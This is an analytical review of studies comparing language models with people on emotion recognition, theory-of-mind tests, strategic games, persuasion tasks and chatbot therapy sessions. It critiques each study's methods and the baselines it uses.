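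Another test asks what somebody should do. Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options are to have fun with friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Experts decided which action would be the most effective. The other three tests come from Geneva. One asks which two emotions a character in a longer story is feeling, and two put the test-taker in difficult situations at work. These are the percentages correct:

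| Test | Models | People in the original studies | Newer sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action (Surbhi) | 78 | 52 | 69 |
| Naming the likely emotion (Alfonso) | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Naming a pair of emotions | 85 | 67 | 68 |
| Handling one's own emotions at work | 86 | 56 | 54 |
| Handling a colleague's emotions at work | 75 | 45 | 54 |
| Average | 81 | 56 | 62 |

In the main comparison, the models scored 81% and people scored 56%, but the 56% comes from earlier studies whose participants were mostly university students. The last column gives results for 467 British and American adults whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited for the second half of their project. These adults took shortened versions of the first two tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the models' lead is closer to 19 percentage points than 25.

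The two workplace tests probably exaggerate the models' lead, because they ask people what they *would* think or do. In one situation, a boss complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has finished an important one. Two of the four thoughts offered are helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. The test-taker picks two and gets half a point for each helpful one. People scored 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Adults can presumably tell which thoughts are helpful, so many of them probably reported honestly that they would feel hard done by, while the models, which have no experience of working for a boss, gave the textbook answer. On the two tests of naming emotions, which don't have this problem, the models' lead over the original samples was 18 points.

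The six models also tended to get the same items right, with an agreement of 0.88 where 1 is perfect, so they provide much less independent evidence than six people would. Schlegel and colleagues nevertheless counted the 60 runs on each test as 60 test-takers in their statistical tests. In a post about the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers acknowledge that they used tidy written situations and tests developed in Australia and Switzerland, and that real conversation is messier.

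Earlier results were less even. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a Russian version of a test based on Salovey and Mayer's theory of emotional intelligence. People average 100 on each scale, with a standard deviation of 15. Over three runs, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 on understanding emotions and 103 to 110 on managing them, but only 85 to 88 on using emotions to help with thinking. Within that last scale, it scored close to the human average on matching emotions to bodily sensations (90 to 104), even though it has no body, and did worst at saying which moods would help with a particular activity (73 to 81). Its answers to both parts were unstable, changing between runs on 40% of the items.

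### Tests that ChatGPT wrote

A model could choose the right option by picking up cues in the wording, so Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. The 467 people each took an original test and its new version. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, and the researchers conclude that the two sets are equally difficult.

That holds only for the average. People's scores for choosing the best action rose from 69% on the original to 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, which was evidently too easy. Their scores for naming a pair of emotions fell from 68% to 47%. The new version of Alfonso's test also had an internal consistency of only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means all the items rank people the same way. The original's 0.41 was poor too, but at 0.11 a person's score barely measures any ability the items share.

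ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, so people's scores on the new tests measure how far they agree with ChatGPT-4. They agreed with it on fewer than half of the emotion pairs, and we can't tell from the scores whether the items were hard or the key was wrong. People did rate those items as less clear than the originals. Still, writing a believable emotional situation takes more than choosing among options, and ChatGPT-4 mostly managed it. When 434 other people compared the new situations with the old ones, they found a close match for only 12% of the new ones, so ChatGPT-4 did more than paraphrase.

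### Reading eyes, upright and upside down

Written tests describe the situation, but in life people often have to judge emotions from a face alone. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test uses 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses which of four words, such as "concerned" or "friendly", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In an early trial, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 got 26 right on one attempt and 27 on another, about the same as the average of 26.2 for British adults. Google's Bard got 10 and 12, and guessing would get nine on average.

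*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with 51 people on the original Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and with 400 people on a newer multiracial version. GPT-4o was more accurate than people on upright faces in both. The original is so widely used that its photographs and answers may have been in the model's training data. But the multiracial version first appeared online in April 2024, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on material up to October 2023, so earlier exposure to the test can't explain that result.

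The researchers also turned the photographs upside down, which makes faces harder for people to read. On the original test, people's accuracy fell by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%. The odds of a correct answer (right answers relative to wrong ones) halved for people and fell almost twelvefold for GPT-4o. For example, halving the odds lowers a score of 70% to 54%, while a twelvefold fall lowers a score of 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o did worse than guessing on inverted faces, while people still did better.

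To score below chance, a solver has to prefer particular wrong answers. Strachan and colleagues measured this by ranking the three wrong words for each face from most to least often chosen and fitting the formula

P(x) = exp(−λx) / [exp(−λ) + exp(−2λ) + exp(−3λ)]

Here x is the rank of a wrong word and λ measures how concentrated the mistakes are. The three wrong words each get a third of the mistakes if λ is 0, and about 67%, 24% and 9% if λ is 1. GPT-4o's λ was higher than people's for both orientations, so it tended to repeat the same mistake.

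Turning the faces upside down also changed the kind of mistakes GPT-4o made. People made similar errors either way, such as taking "threatening" for "angry". GPT-4o made that error too on upright faces, but on inverted ones it repeatedly took "threatening" for "scared", the error people were least likely to make. Mistaking a threatening person for a scared one could lead someone to try to calm them instead of backing away.

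Strachan and colleagues infer that GPT-4o processes inverted faces differently from people. The change in its errors is fairly good evidence for this, but its consistency is weaker evidence, because they compared 200 runs of one model with 200 different people, who would naturally vary more. OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images. The simplest explanation is that the model saw very few inverted faces in training, in which case the result would tell us about its vision and little about its grasp of feelings. The model also did better on white than on non-white faces, which people did not do overall. This difference may likewise come from its training images, and would matter much more in practice.

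A high score on upright faces is also limited evidence. *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026) lists concerns that recent reviews have raised about the original test: researchers disagree about which ability it measures, its reliability is fairly low, and scores vary with vocabulary, education and culture. Knowing fine distinctions between emotion words helps on the test, and language models have larger vocabularies than most people. The photographs come from magazines, so the answer key can't be based on what the people in them said they were feeling.

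### Whose answer counts

The same answers can score very differently on a third-person key and a first-person one. Suppose 100 people burst into tears at work, as Sydney did in the Social IQa item, and 60 of them feel relieved afterwards while 40 feel worse. Onlookers who consider the typical case will choose relief. A test-taker who always answers "relief" gets 100% by the onlookers' key but only 60% by the reports of the people who cried. To score above 60%, the test-taker would need information about the individuals, because knowing more about people in general wouldn't help.

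Using people's own reports of their feelings as the correct answers has weaknesses too. People forget how they felt, hide it, or lack a word for it, and if Carruthers is right, they work out their own feelings partly in the way they work out other people's. But someone who wants to comfort Sydney needs to know how Sydney feels, and Sydney's own report is the best evidence of that.

Answer keys based on writers' own reports of their emotions often disagree with keys based on other people's judgements. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to label the emotions in their own texts, then compared these labels with those given by other people and by language models. Both frequently missed what the writers reported, but the models almost always did better than the human annotators. People were more accurate about writers who were demographically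 similar to them. Simulation theory predicts this, but similar people also share background knowledge, which would help just as much if people infer emotions from a theory of how minds work.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested emotion-recognition systems trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports of their feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored about 0.3 for how pleasant a feeling was and about 0 for how intense or energetic it was. When speakers discussed something personally significant, the score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, perhaps because people show their feelings more openly when the subject matters to them. A system trained only on what observers see would therefore do well in emotional moments and poorly in ordinary ones.

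Language models have also been good at judging what people felt in stories from their own lives. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, studied empathic accuracy, which researchers usually measure by comparing an observer's ratings of a storyteller's emotions with the storyteller's own. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts of people describing emotional events, while 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students, even though some of the students had seen and heard the speakers. Faces and voices may still be useful elsewhere, since people who tell a story for a camera put much of what they felt into words.

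### CAREBench

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with first-person answers, using 1,000 true stories. People in the UK and the US described a recent event that had stirred their emotions. A chatbot asked them questions and assembled their replies into a short narrative, which they could correct. Participants then explained how they had appraised the event: how much it mattered, how certain they were about it, whether it suited their goals, how much control they had, and who was responsible. They also rated it on 22 more detailed appraisal scales, rated the intensity of their positive and negative emotions, and chose as many emotion words as applied.

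For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the narrative and answered the same questions as if they were the storyteller. Six models did the same, and Sun and colleagues scored everyone against the storytellers' own answers. For emotion words they used the F1 score, which combines two fractions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the words an observer chose that the storyteller also chose, and recall is the share of the storyteller's words that the observer found. If the storyteller felt relieved, proud and grateful, and an observer chose "relieved" and "happy", precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. These are the results for the human observers and the two strongest models:

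| Measure | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in intensity of positive emotion (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Error in intensity of negative emotion (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Negative words, F1 averaged over stories | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive words, F1 averaged over stories | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
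| Positive words, F1 with all stories pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Explanation judged consistent with the storyteller's | 0.448 | 0.570 | 0.569 |
| Explanation judged the best match | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.121 |

Both models beat the human observers on appraisal ratings, the intensity of emotions and negative words. The error scores may make the models look slightly better than they are, because cautious guesses tend to get lower errors. Suppose a storyteller's true rating is equally likely to be 2 or 4. An observer who guesses one of the two is right half the time and two points out otherwise, which gives an average error of 1.41 by this measure. An observer who always answers 3 knows no more but is always one point out, which gives an error of 1. Caution doesn't explain the lead on negative words, where a model has to commit to an answer.

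Sun and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that models fall short on choosing positive words and explaining appraisals. When the researchers averaged results story by story, the models were clearly worse than people at choosing positive words, mainly because they left out words such as "hopeful" and "grateful" that storytellers had chosen. When they pooled the words from all the stories, people and the two models were about level. Judges who read a sample of explanations from 100 stories found the models' explanations consistent with the storyteller's more often than the human observers' were, and Claude's were the best match about as often as the human ones. The models' explanations fell short mainly on automatic measures of how closely the wording matched the storyteller's, and those differences were tiny (on one measure, people scored 0.163 and Claude 0.157).

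The models' use of their own explanations is stronger evidence of a weakness. When Sun and colleagues gave a model the storyteller's account of the appraisal, its ratings improved, but when they gave it its own account, its choice of negative words got worse. GPT-5.2's F1 score fell by 0.103, from above the human observers' score to below it. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations and then apparently relied on the exaggeration.

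The models were also poor at predicting where people would disagree. Sun and colleagues ran the four smaller models repeatedly and checked whether their answers varied most on the appraisals that the five strangers disagreed about. The correlation between the models' variation and the strangers' disagreement never exceeded 0.28, even when the researchers told the models about the observers' personalities and backgrounds.

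Every human score in the table is an average over individual strangers, who knew the storyteller only from a story of about 95 words. A friend of the storyteller might do much better, but nobody has tested friends on these stories.

### Giving help and receiving it

People can also judge a feeling differently depending on their role in an event. For *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about help on a Chinese university campus. In one, it starts to pour after class and someone without an umbrella asks to share a deskmate's. Each scenario had four versions, which differed in, for example, whether the person needed the help urgently or not at all. Half of the 48 students read every scenario as the person receiving help, and the other half as the person giving it. All of them rated how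 grateful the receiver felt on a five-point scale.

Givers underestimated how grateful receivers would be. Receivers rated their own imagined gratitude at 4.16 on average, while givers guessed 3.41, an estimated gap of 0.756. Givers also thought that the help had taken them less effort than receivers supposed. Chen and colleagues suggest that social norms lead givers to play down what they do and receivers to emphasise it.

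They put the same texts to 12 models, two each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao families, 30 times per text:

| | People | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gratitude when the need was pressing, compared with no need | 1.325 | 1.159 to 1.825 |
| Extra gratitude when rating as receiver, compared with giver | 0.756 | 0.047 to 0.727 |

The models responded to the situation about as strongly as people did, and 11 of the 12 responded more strongly. But 11 of them distinguished between giver and receiver less than people did. The exception, Doubao-2.1-Pro, matched people on gratitude but not on how much effort the help had taken. Telling the models that they were Chinese university students and should answer from their own genuine impressions increased the difference between giver and receiver by only 0.10 on average, when it was 0.44 below the human figure.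 Translating the stories into English, where it is clearer who is doing what, helped five of the six Chinese companies' models, but they still fell short of the human figure.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a lack of sensitivity to perspective. The models do differ from people here, but whether that is a failure depends on the task. If the task is to predict how grateful a receiver feels, the students who answered as givers got it wrong, and a model that gives similar ratings as giver and as receiver may have avoided their bias. But explaining to a giver why a friend seems so touched by a small favour requires knowing about the bias, which most of these models underestimate.

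The test setup may also have reduced the models' gap. Each student read 96 stories in a row from the same side and had time to settle into the role, whereas the models were given each story separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in every model, so the results don't show how the models would do with it.

### Where the gap remains

Being good at one part of emotional understanding doesn't guarantee being good at another. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items that experts had written in Chinese and English. The items cover perception (naming emotions), cognition (predicting emotions, judging what is socially appropriate, and recognising a crisis) and interaction (replying to someone in distress). The perception and cognition items have correct answers. For interaction, the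 researchers compared the models' replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

GPT-5 was second of the nine models on perception and cognition in Chinese, with 63%, but last in the ratings of its replies. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, got 52% of the Chinese questions right but had the second-best replies, and in English its replies beat GPT-5's in almost every comparison that wasn't a draw. One test case involved a wife whose husband came home late on their anniversary without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to raise the matter with him, while Doubao, the best-rated model in Chinese, put into words the hurt she had left unspoken. GPT-5 recognised her feelings but still gave a worse reply, which suggests that companies train their models to say different things, since knowing what someone feels doesn't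 determine how to respond.

All nine models did worse at recognising hidden emotions than obvious ones. In English, the best score on hidden emotions was 38%, compared with 60% for obvious ones. In one item, a senior colleague dismisses a junior's proposal as "immature" without giving reasons, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the answer key gives resentful or dissatisfied. The distinction is fine, and a real junior might well feel both. GPT-5.1 had little trouble with *CogToM*'s hidden-emotion stories, so the difficulty seems to come from working out what people imply in ordinary talk, and perhaps partly from the experts' choice of words. Lv and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, so the 38% can't show that models are worse than people at this.

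With short written accounts, models are better than the average person at saying what someone in a described situation will typically feel, and about as good as strangers, or better, at judging what a particular writer or storyteller did feel. The claim that they infer emotions less well than people is therefore out of date for such accounts. Earlier models did worse than people at reading photographs of eyes, but GPT-4o did better when the photographs were upright. Models still do less well than people at capturing how differently the two sides of an event see it, recognising the range of positive emotions in a single story, and predicting where observers will disagree. Some of these gaps are small, and the first partly reflects a human bias that the models don't share. Models also score poorly against experts' answers on what people leave unsaid, but there is no human baseline to show whether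 people would do better.

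## Games, persuasion and live conversation

Unlike Sally in the false-belief story, the other side in a game, negotiation or conversation reacts to what a participant does, so acting on a prediction can make it wrong. No narrator explains what the other side knows and wants, so participants have to find out by watching or asking, and judge when they know enough to act. A model that answers questions about stories well may therefore do badly when it takes part in an interaction.

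### An employee and an employer

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play two games against computer programs. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. The employer wants to inspect only when the employee shirks, so each tries to guess what the other will do. The researchers had 67 people play the employee for 150 rounds and told them the employer was a real person.

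For the employee, the advantage of working over shirking is

advantage of working = 50 − 100 × P

where P is the probability that the employer will not inspect. The players differ in how they estimate P. A first-order player watches what the employer does. A second-order player also considers what the employer will conclude from the employee's own behaviour. One formula covers both:

new P = P + η × (E − P) + κ × (W − Q)

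E is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the last round and 0 if it did. W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if they shirked, and Q is the probability the employer gave to the employee working. The weights η and κ set how strongly each surprise counts. For a first-order player, κ is zero.

Suppose that both weights are 0.3, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.2, and that in the last round the employee worked and the employer inspected. A first-order player lowers P to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35. Working is now 15 points better than shirking, so this player works again. A second-order player also reasons that the employer, having just seen the employee work, will expect the same next time and see less need to inspect. This adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24 to P, raising it to 0.59. Working is now 9 points worse than shirking, so the second-order player shirks.

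The program playing the employer used both kinds of reasoning, with some randomness added. Four models faced it, and three of them also played with an instruction to predict the employer's choice in each round before making their own. The fourth, GPT-5, did not get this instruction because it reasons at length by default.

| Player | Points per round | Rounds spent working | Rounds with a change of choice |
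|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | 27.8 | 47% | 70% |
| People | about 27 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | 53% |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | 25.1 | 40% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict | 22.4 | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | – | – |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when given the instruction, did not differ significantly from people in earnings, and all the others earned less. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, which is close to the worst strategy against an employer who learns.

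The instruction raised every model's score, but mostly not through good predictions. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance yet earned eight points more per round than before. If the game pays 50 points for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one, which is consistent with the scores, tossing a coin would earn an average of 25 per round. By that measure, people and GPT-5 did only slightly better than a coin toss, and the models without the instruction did worse because they were so predictable. Much of the instruction's benefit may have come from making the models vary their choices.

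Sohail and colleagues also tested which rule best described each player's choices. The second-order rule fitted best for people, GPT-5, and the prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. A rule that learns only from its own rewards, and ignores the employer, fitted best for the unprompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, but it still described their play poorly. Simulated players following that rule chose to work in 59% and 66% of rounds, whereas the two models had done so in 5% and 1%. The second-order rule reproduced people's behaviour well. For GPT-5, it predicted a change of choice in 43% of rounds, compared with the actual 53%, so "GPT-5 reasons at the second order" is an approximation even as a description of its play.

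### Opponents of three depths

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, which tests whether a player can adjust to opponents who reason to different depths. A level-0 opponent follows its own habits. A level-1 opponent assumes that you follow yours, so if you often play rock, it plays paper. A level-2 opponent assumes that you are trying to exploit its habits, so if it has often played rock, it expects paper from you and plays scissors, which you can beat with rock. To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the opponent, because reasoning two steps further can lose.

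In this game, 184 people played 40 rounds against each of the three opponents, and the researchers included 172 of them in the score comparison. GPT-5 and DeepSeek played the same opponents, with the choices renamed J, Q and Z because models favour certain moves in the familiar version. A win added a point and a loss subtracted one.

GPT-5 scored higher than both people and DeepSeek against every opponent. For each additional level of depth in the opponent's reasoning, the average score per round fell by 0.03 for people and by 0.23 for DeepSeek, or 0.12 when DeepSeek had to predict first. GPT-5's score rose by 0.06. The researchers then used a statistical model to infer, round by round, how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 reasoned one step beyond all three opponents. People and DeepSeek clearly did so against the simplest opponent, partly did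 so against the middle one, and did not against the deepest.

The inference about depth is less certain than the scores. It excluded the 45% of rounds in which the player seemed to have no dominant belief about the opponent. Players who adjusted correctly more often also did not reliably score higher, as the correlations were at most 0.18 and none was significant.

GPT-5 also had easier conditions. Each prompt listed the last ten rounds, and the model had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison fairer. The opponents were programs following fixed rules, so a player good at spotting patterns in a ten-line record might beat them without any idea of what an opponent believes. Human opponents would be less regular. Still, the result shows a model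 adapting to an opponent that was adapting to it, and doing so better than people did, which no story test could have shown.

### Three proposals and nine facts

In the games, players could see the other side's moves after every round. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gave players a harder problem, in which they had to ask questions to learn about the other side. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, and the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. Each proposal affects three things, which for AI policy are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

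The researchers arranged the facts so that the target starts out preferring C, would choose A after learning two particular missing facts, and would choose B after learning everything. In one game, the target likes fast development, and the persuader wins by revealing that A speeds it up and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target switches to B.

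A persuader therefore has to know what the target values and what it already knows. The screen showed this information in half of the games, and the persuader had to ask for it in the rest. The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it.

Moore and colleagues worked out how often a persuader would win by revealing n facts at random, with repeats allowed:

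P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two facts that spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both needed facts come up. The result is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

The researchers compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table gives the percentage of games each persuader won, including two later experiments in which the target was a person:

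| Target | People, had to ask | People, could see | o3, had to ask | o3, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program | 29 | 22 | 6 | 65 |
| A person playing a role, with assigned values | 34 | 35 | 51 | 66 |
| A person with their own values | 37 | 54 | 43 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 was very good at choosing which facts to reveal when it could see the target's mental state. When it had to find this out for itself, its success rate was 6%, close to what revealing facts at random would achieve. It asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with people's 6.1, but revealed 5.3 facts, more than twice as many as people did, in a game where revealing too much means losing.

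Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference in kind, with people using a causal model of the target's mind and o3 relying on learned associations. They concede that o3's failure could also come from weak multi-step planning, poor tracking of what it had learned, or trouble with a conversation partner who behaves so unlike a person. But people lost 78% of games even when the target's knowledge and wishes were on the screen, so having a causal model of minds did not help them much with nine facts and three proposals. It is safer to conclude that o3 could work out what to say when it was shown what the target knew and wanted, but couldn't reliably find this out itself. Asking was also what helped couples most when they predicted each other's opinions.

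### Persuading people

o3's disadvantage disappeared when the targets were people. When it had to ask about the target's values, it won 51% of games against role-players, although it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was not significant in those games, but it was significant when both o3 and the human persuaders could see the target's values.

To find out how o3 won, the researchers checked whether the same messages would have persuaded the program, which responds only to relevant facts. In games against role-players where the persuader had to ask questions, the messages would have worked on the program 2% of the time, for both o3 and human persuaders. Both were winning mostly by means that don't work on such a listener.

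The targets never chose worse than the program would have. In 61% of these games they made the same choice, in 20% they chose something equally good for them, and in 19% something better. Part of the difference comes from ties between proposals, where the program kept its original preference but a person might go along with the persuader without losing anything. People also volunteered what they wanted to know or achieve, so the persuader didn't need to ask. A model trained largely on cooperative conversation may be well prepared for such partners but badly prepared for ones who volunteer nothing.

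When targets had their own opinions, persuaders could also sway them by changing what they cared about. For example, o3 argued in one conversation that tight safety controls often hide problems. It won 94% of these games when it could see the target's survey answers, but that figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers had to discard more than half of all games in this experiment, mostly because the target's opening choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey.

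These experiments strongly support one of Moore and colleagues' conclusions, that success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind. This applies to people too, who asked few questions once their targets were human. A persuader can succeed by making many arguments on a familiar subject without tailoring them to the listener.

### Arranging what others see

Persuaders can also change beliefs without saying anything, by controlling what somebody sees. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* turned the Sally-Anne story into a task of this kind. The solver receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, and moves characters and objects to achieve it. One solution is to bring Liam into the break room while Ava is there, send him out, and then move Ava elsewhere.

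The researchers also turned each goal into a finished story with questions about who believed what, so the same problem existed in two forms. A model passed the question form only if it answered every question about the story correctly. On the 440 problems that involved a false belief, the models passed the following percentages:

| Model | Answering questions | Bringing the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
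| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |

The four models did about equally well on the questions, with GPT-5 slightly behind, but GPT-5 was far ahead when they had to act. It achieved 74 of the 102 goals whose questions it had got wrong, so its failures on the questions hardly predicted its failures in action. The researchers can't explain the difference, but suggest that training models to act as agents may have made the active form of the test more natural for GPT-5.

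The strongest model of 2025 could therefore plan how to produce a belief. The 40 human participants scored lower, but their success on false beliefs varied by only about two percentage points between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, compared with four or five for the four models. The task doesn't require discovering what the characters want, which o3 failed at, because they have no wishes and go where the solver sends them. In this respect it resembles the games in which o3 could see the target's mind.

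### Two hundred conversations

People increasingly talk to chatbots about how they feel, and most conversations aren't about winning a game or an argument. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real conversations between 11 American adults and eight chatbots. The participants didn't know the chatbots' names. The topics came from a list of 50, ranging from hobbies to money and romantic relationships.

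Participants could mark any point where their mood shifted, choosing from the 20 emotion words in a standard mood questionnaire. For each of the chatbot's replies, they answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have wanted it to do. They also compared each reply with one the chatbot wrote after learning their preferences and with one they wrote themselves.

Eleven models from 2024 to 2026 then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict all of this from the text alone. They also drafted a reply at each turn, which another model scored.

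| Skill | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking feelings, with credit for near misses | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
| Judging what the person wanted the chatbot to do | Mistral Large | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Predicting which reply the person preferred | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Writing a reply | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 2.5 72B |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model at picking the reply the person preferred, choosing correctly in 65% of comparisons, where guessing gets 50%. But it was the worst at yes-or-no questions about what the person wanted, scoring 77% against Mistral Large's 83%. On average, five of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the replies in an order closer to the reverse of the person's ranking than to the person's actual ranking. Every model was better at judging what the chatbot had done than what the person had wanted.

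Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in conversation consists of largely separate skills. Their results support this for predicting preferences, where the models differed a lot. The evidence is weaker for tracking feelings. When only exact matches with the person's emotion words counted, ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on the F1 measure, and the differences across all eleven were not significant. A ranking based on differences that small is mostly noise, so it wouldn't correlate with rankings on other skills even if the skills were related. The writing scores depend on a single judge, Mistral Large, which was also one of the models tested.

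The models were much worse at tracking the feelings of the five participants with mental health diagnoses than those of the six without, scoring 0.202 and 0.310 respectively with credit for near misses. All eleven models showed this gap, but with so few participants, it may reflect particular individuals as much as diagnoses. Giving the models each participant's personality scores and starting mood did not improve most models' overall results.

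The human baseline covered only three people and seven conversations. The participants correctly predicted the preferred reply in 50% to 72% of comparisons and the wanted behaviour 74% to 81% of the time, about the same range as the models. Predicting what a stranger wants from a reply seems to be hard for both people and models.

The models tested in *AttuneBench* read conversations with real participants but never talked to them. A model's draft reply had no effect on what the person wrote next, so a model that misread someone early on got the same conversation as one that didn't.

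### Therapy sessions

In therapy, the therapist has to find out what the client believes, and researchers have a scale for judging how well therapists do this. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues had 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each have one session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. This therapy helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the participants were university students with problems such as worrying, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. The sessions lasted 30 minutes, and a second model kept track of the time and prompted the chatbot to move on to the next stage.

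Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the 66-point Cognitive Therapy Scale, where a score of 40 counts as competent. The chatbot reached that score in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies.

Overall, the chatbot did worse than the therapists by 0.3 of a standard deviation, a small but significant difference. Against the six highest-quality earlier studies, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Against five medium-quality studies, the chatbot did better than the therapists by half a standard deviation. Its overall deficit must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, which are presumably the weakest.

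The averages also hide differences within the scale. The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as showing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on techniques that depend on the particular client: identifying the beliefs behind the problem, leading the client to notice things for themselves, and adapting the treatment. This is similar to the persuasion game, where o3 had plenty to say but was weak at finding out what its particular target needed to hear.

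The evidence for both halves of that split has weaknesses. The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's work, and they used a scale designed for recordings, in which raters can hear tone of voice. The human scores came from other studies with other clients, some of whom may have had more serious problems. Herbener also warned, in Dolan's report, that showing skill to a rater is not the same as helping the client, and that chatbots tend to affirm people too readily when a therapist might need to challenge them.

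Psychiatric News (2025) describes an earlier study in which an experienced psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with someone playing the same patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals read the transcripts without being told that AI was involved, and 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The study had only one therapist and one acted patient, so it is weak evidence about therapists in general, and the model dates from 2022.

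### Feeling understood

A client may feel understood by a reply that would have suited almost anyone. "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you're upset" fits grief, overwork or a quarrel with a sister. If generic replies like this are enough to make people feel understood, warmth ratings and user preferences are weak evidence that a chatbot has understood someone correctly.

*AttuneBench* comes closest to testing this. The models had the most trouble identifying feelings in conversations after which people's mood was worse, scoring 0.195 compared with 0.287 when mood had improved. Yet they were best at predicting which reply the person would prefer in those same conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best predictor of preferred replies, almost never identified what had felt wrong to participants in the conversations they rated lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Scores that close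 to zero may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, since other Claude models did better. The other results are harder to dismiss, and they agree with the finding that GPT-5 named feelings well but wrote the least liked replies of nine models.

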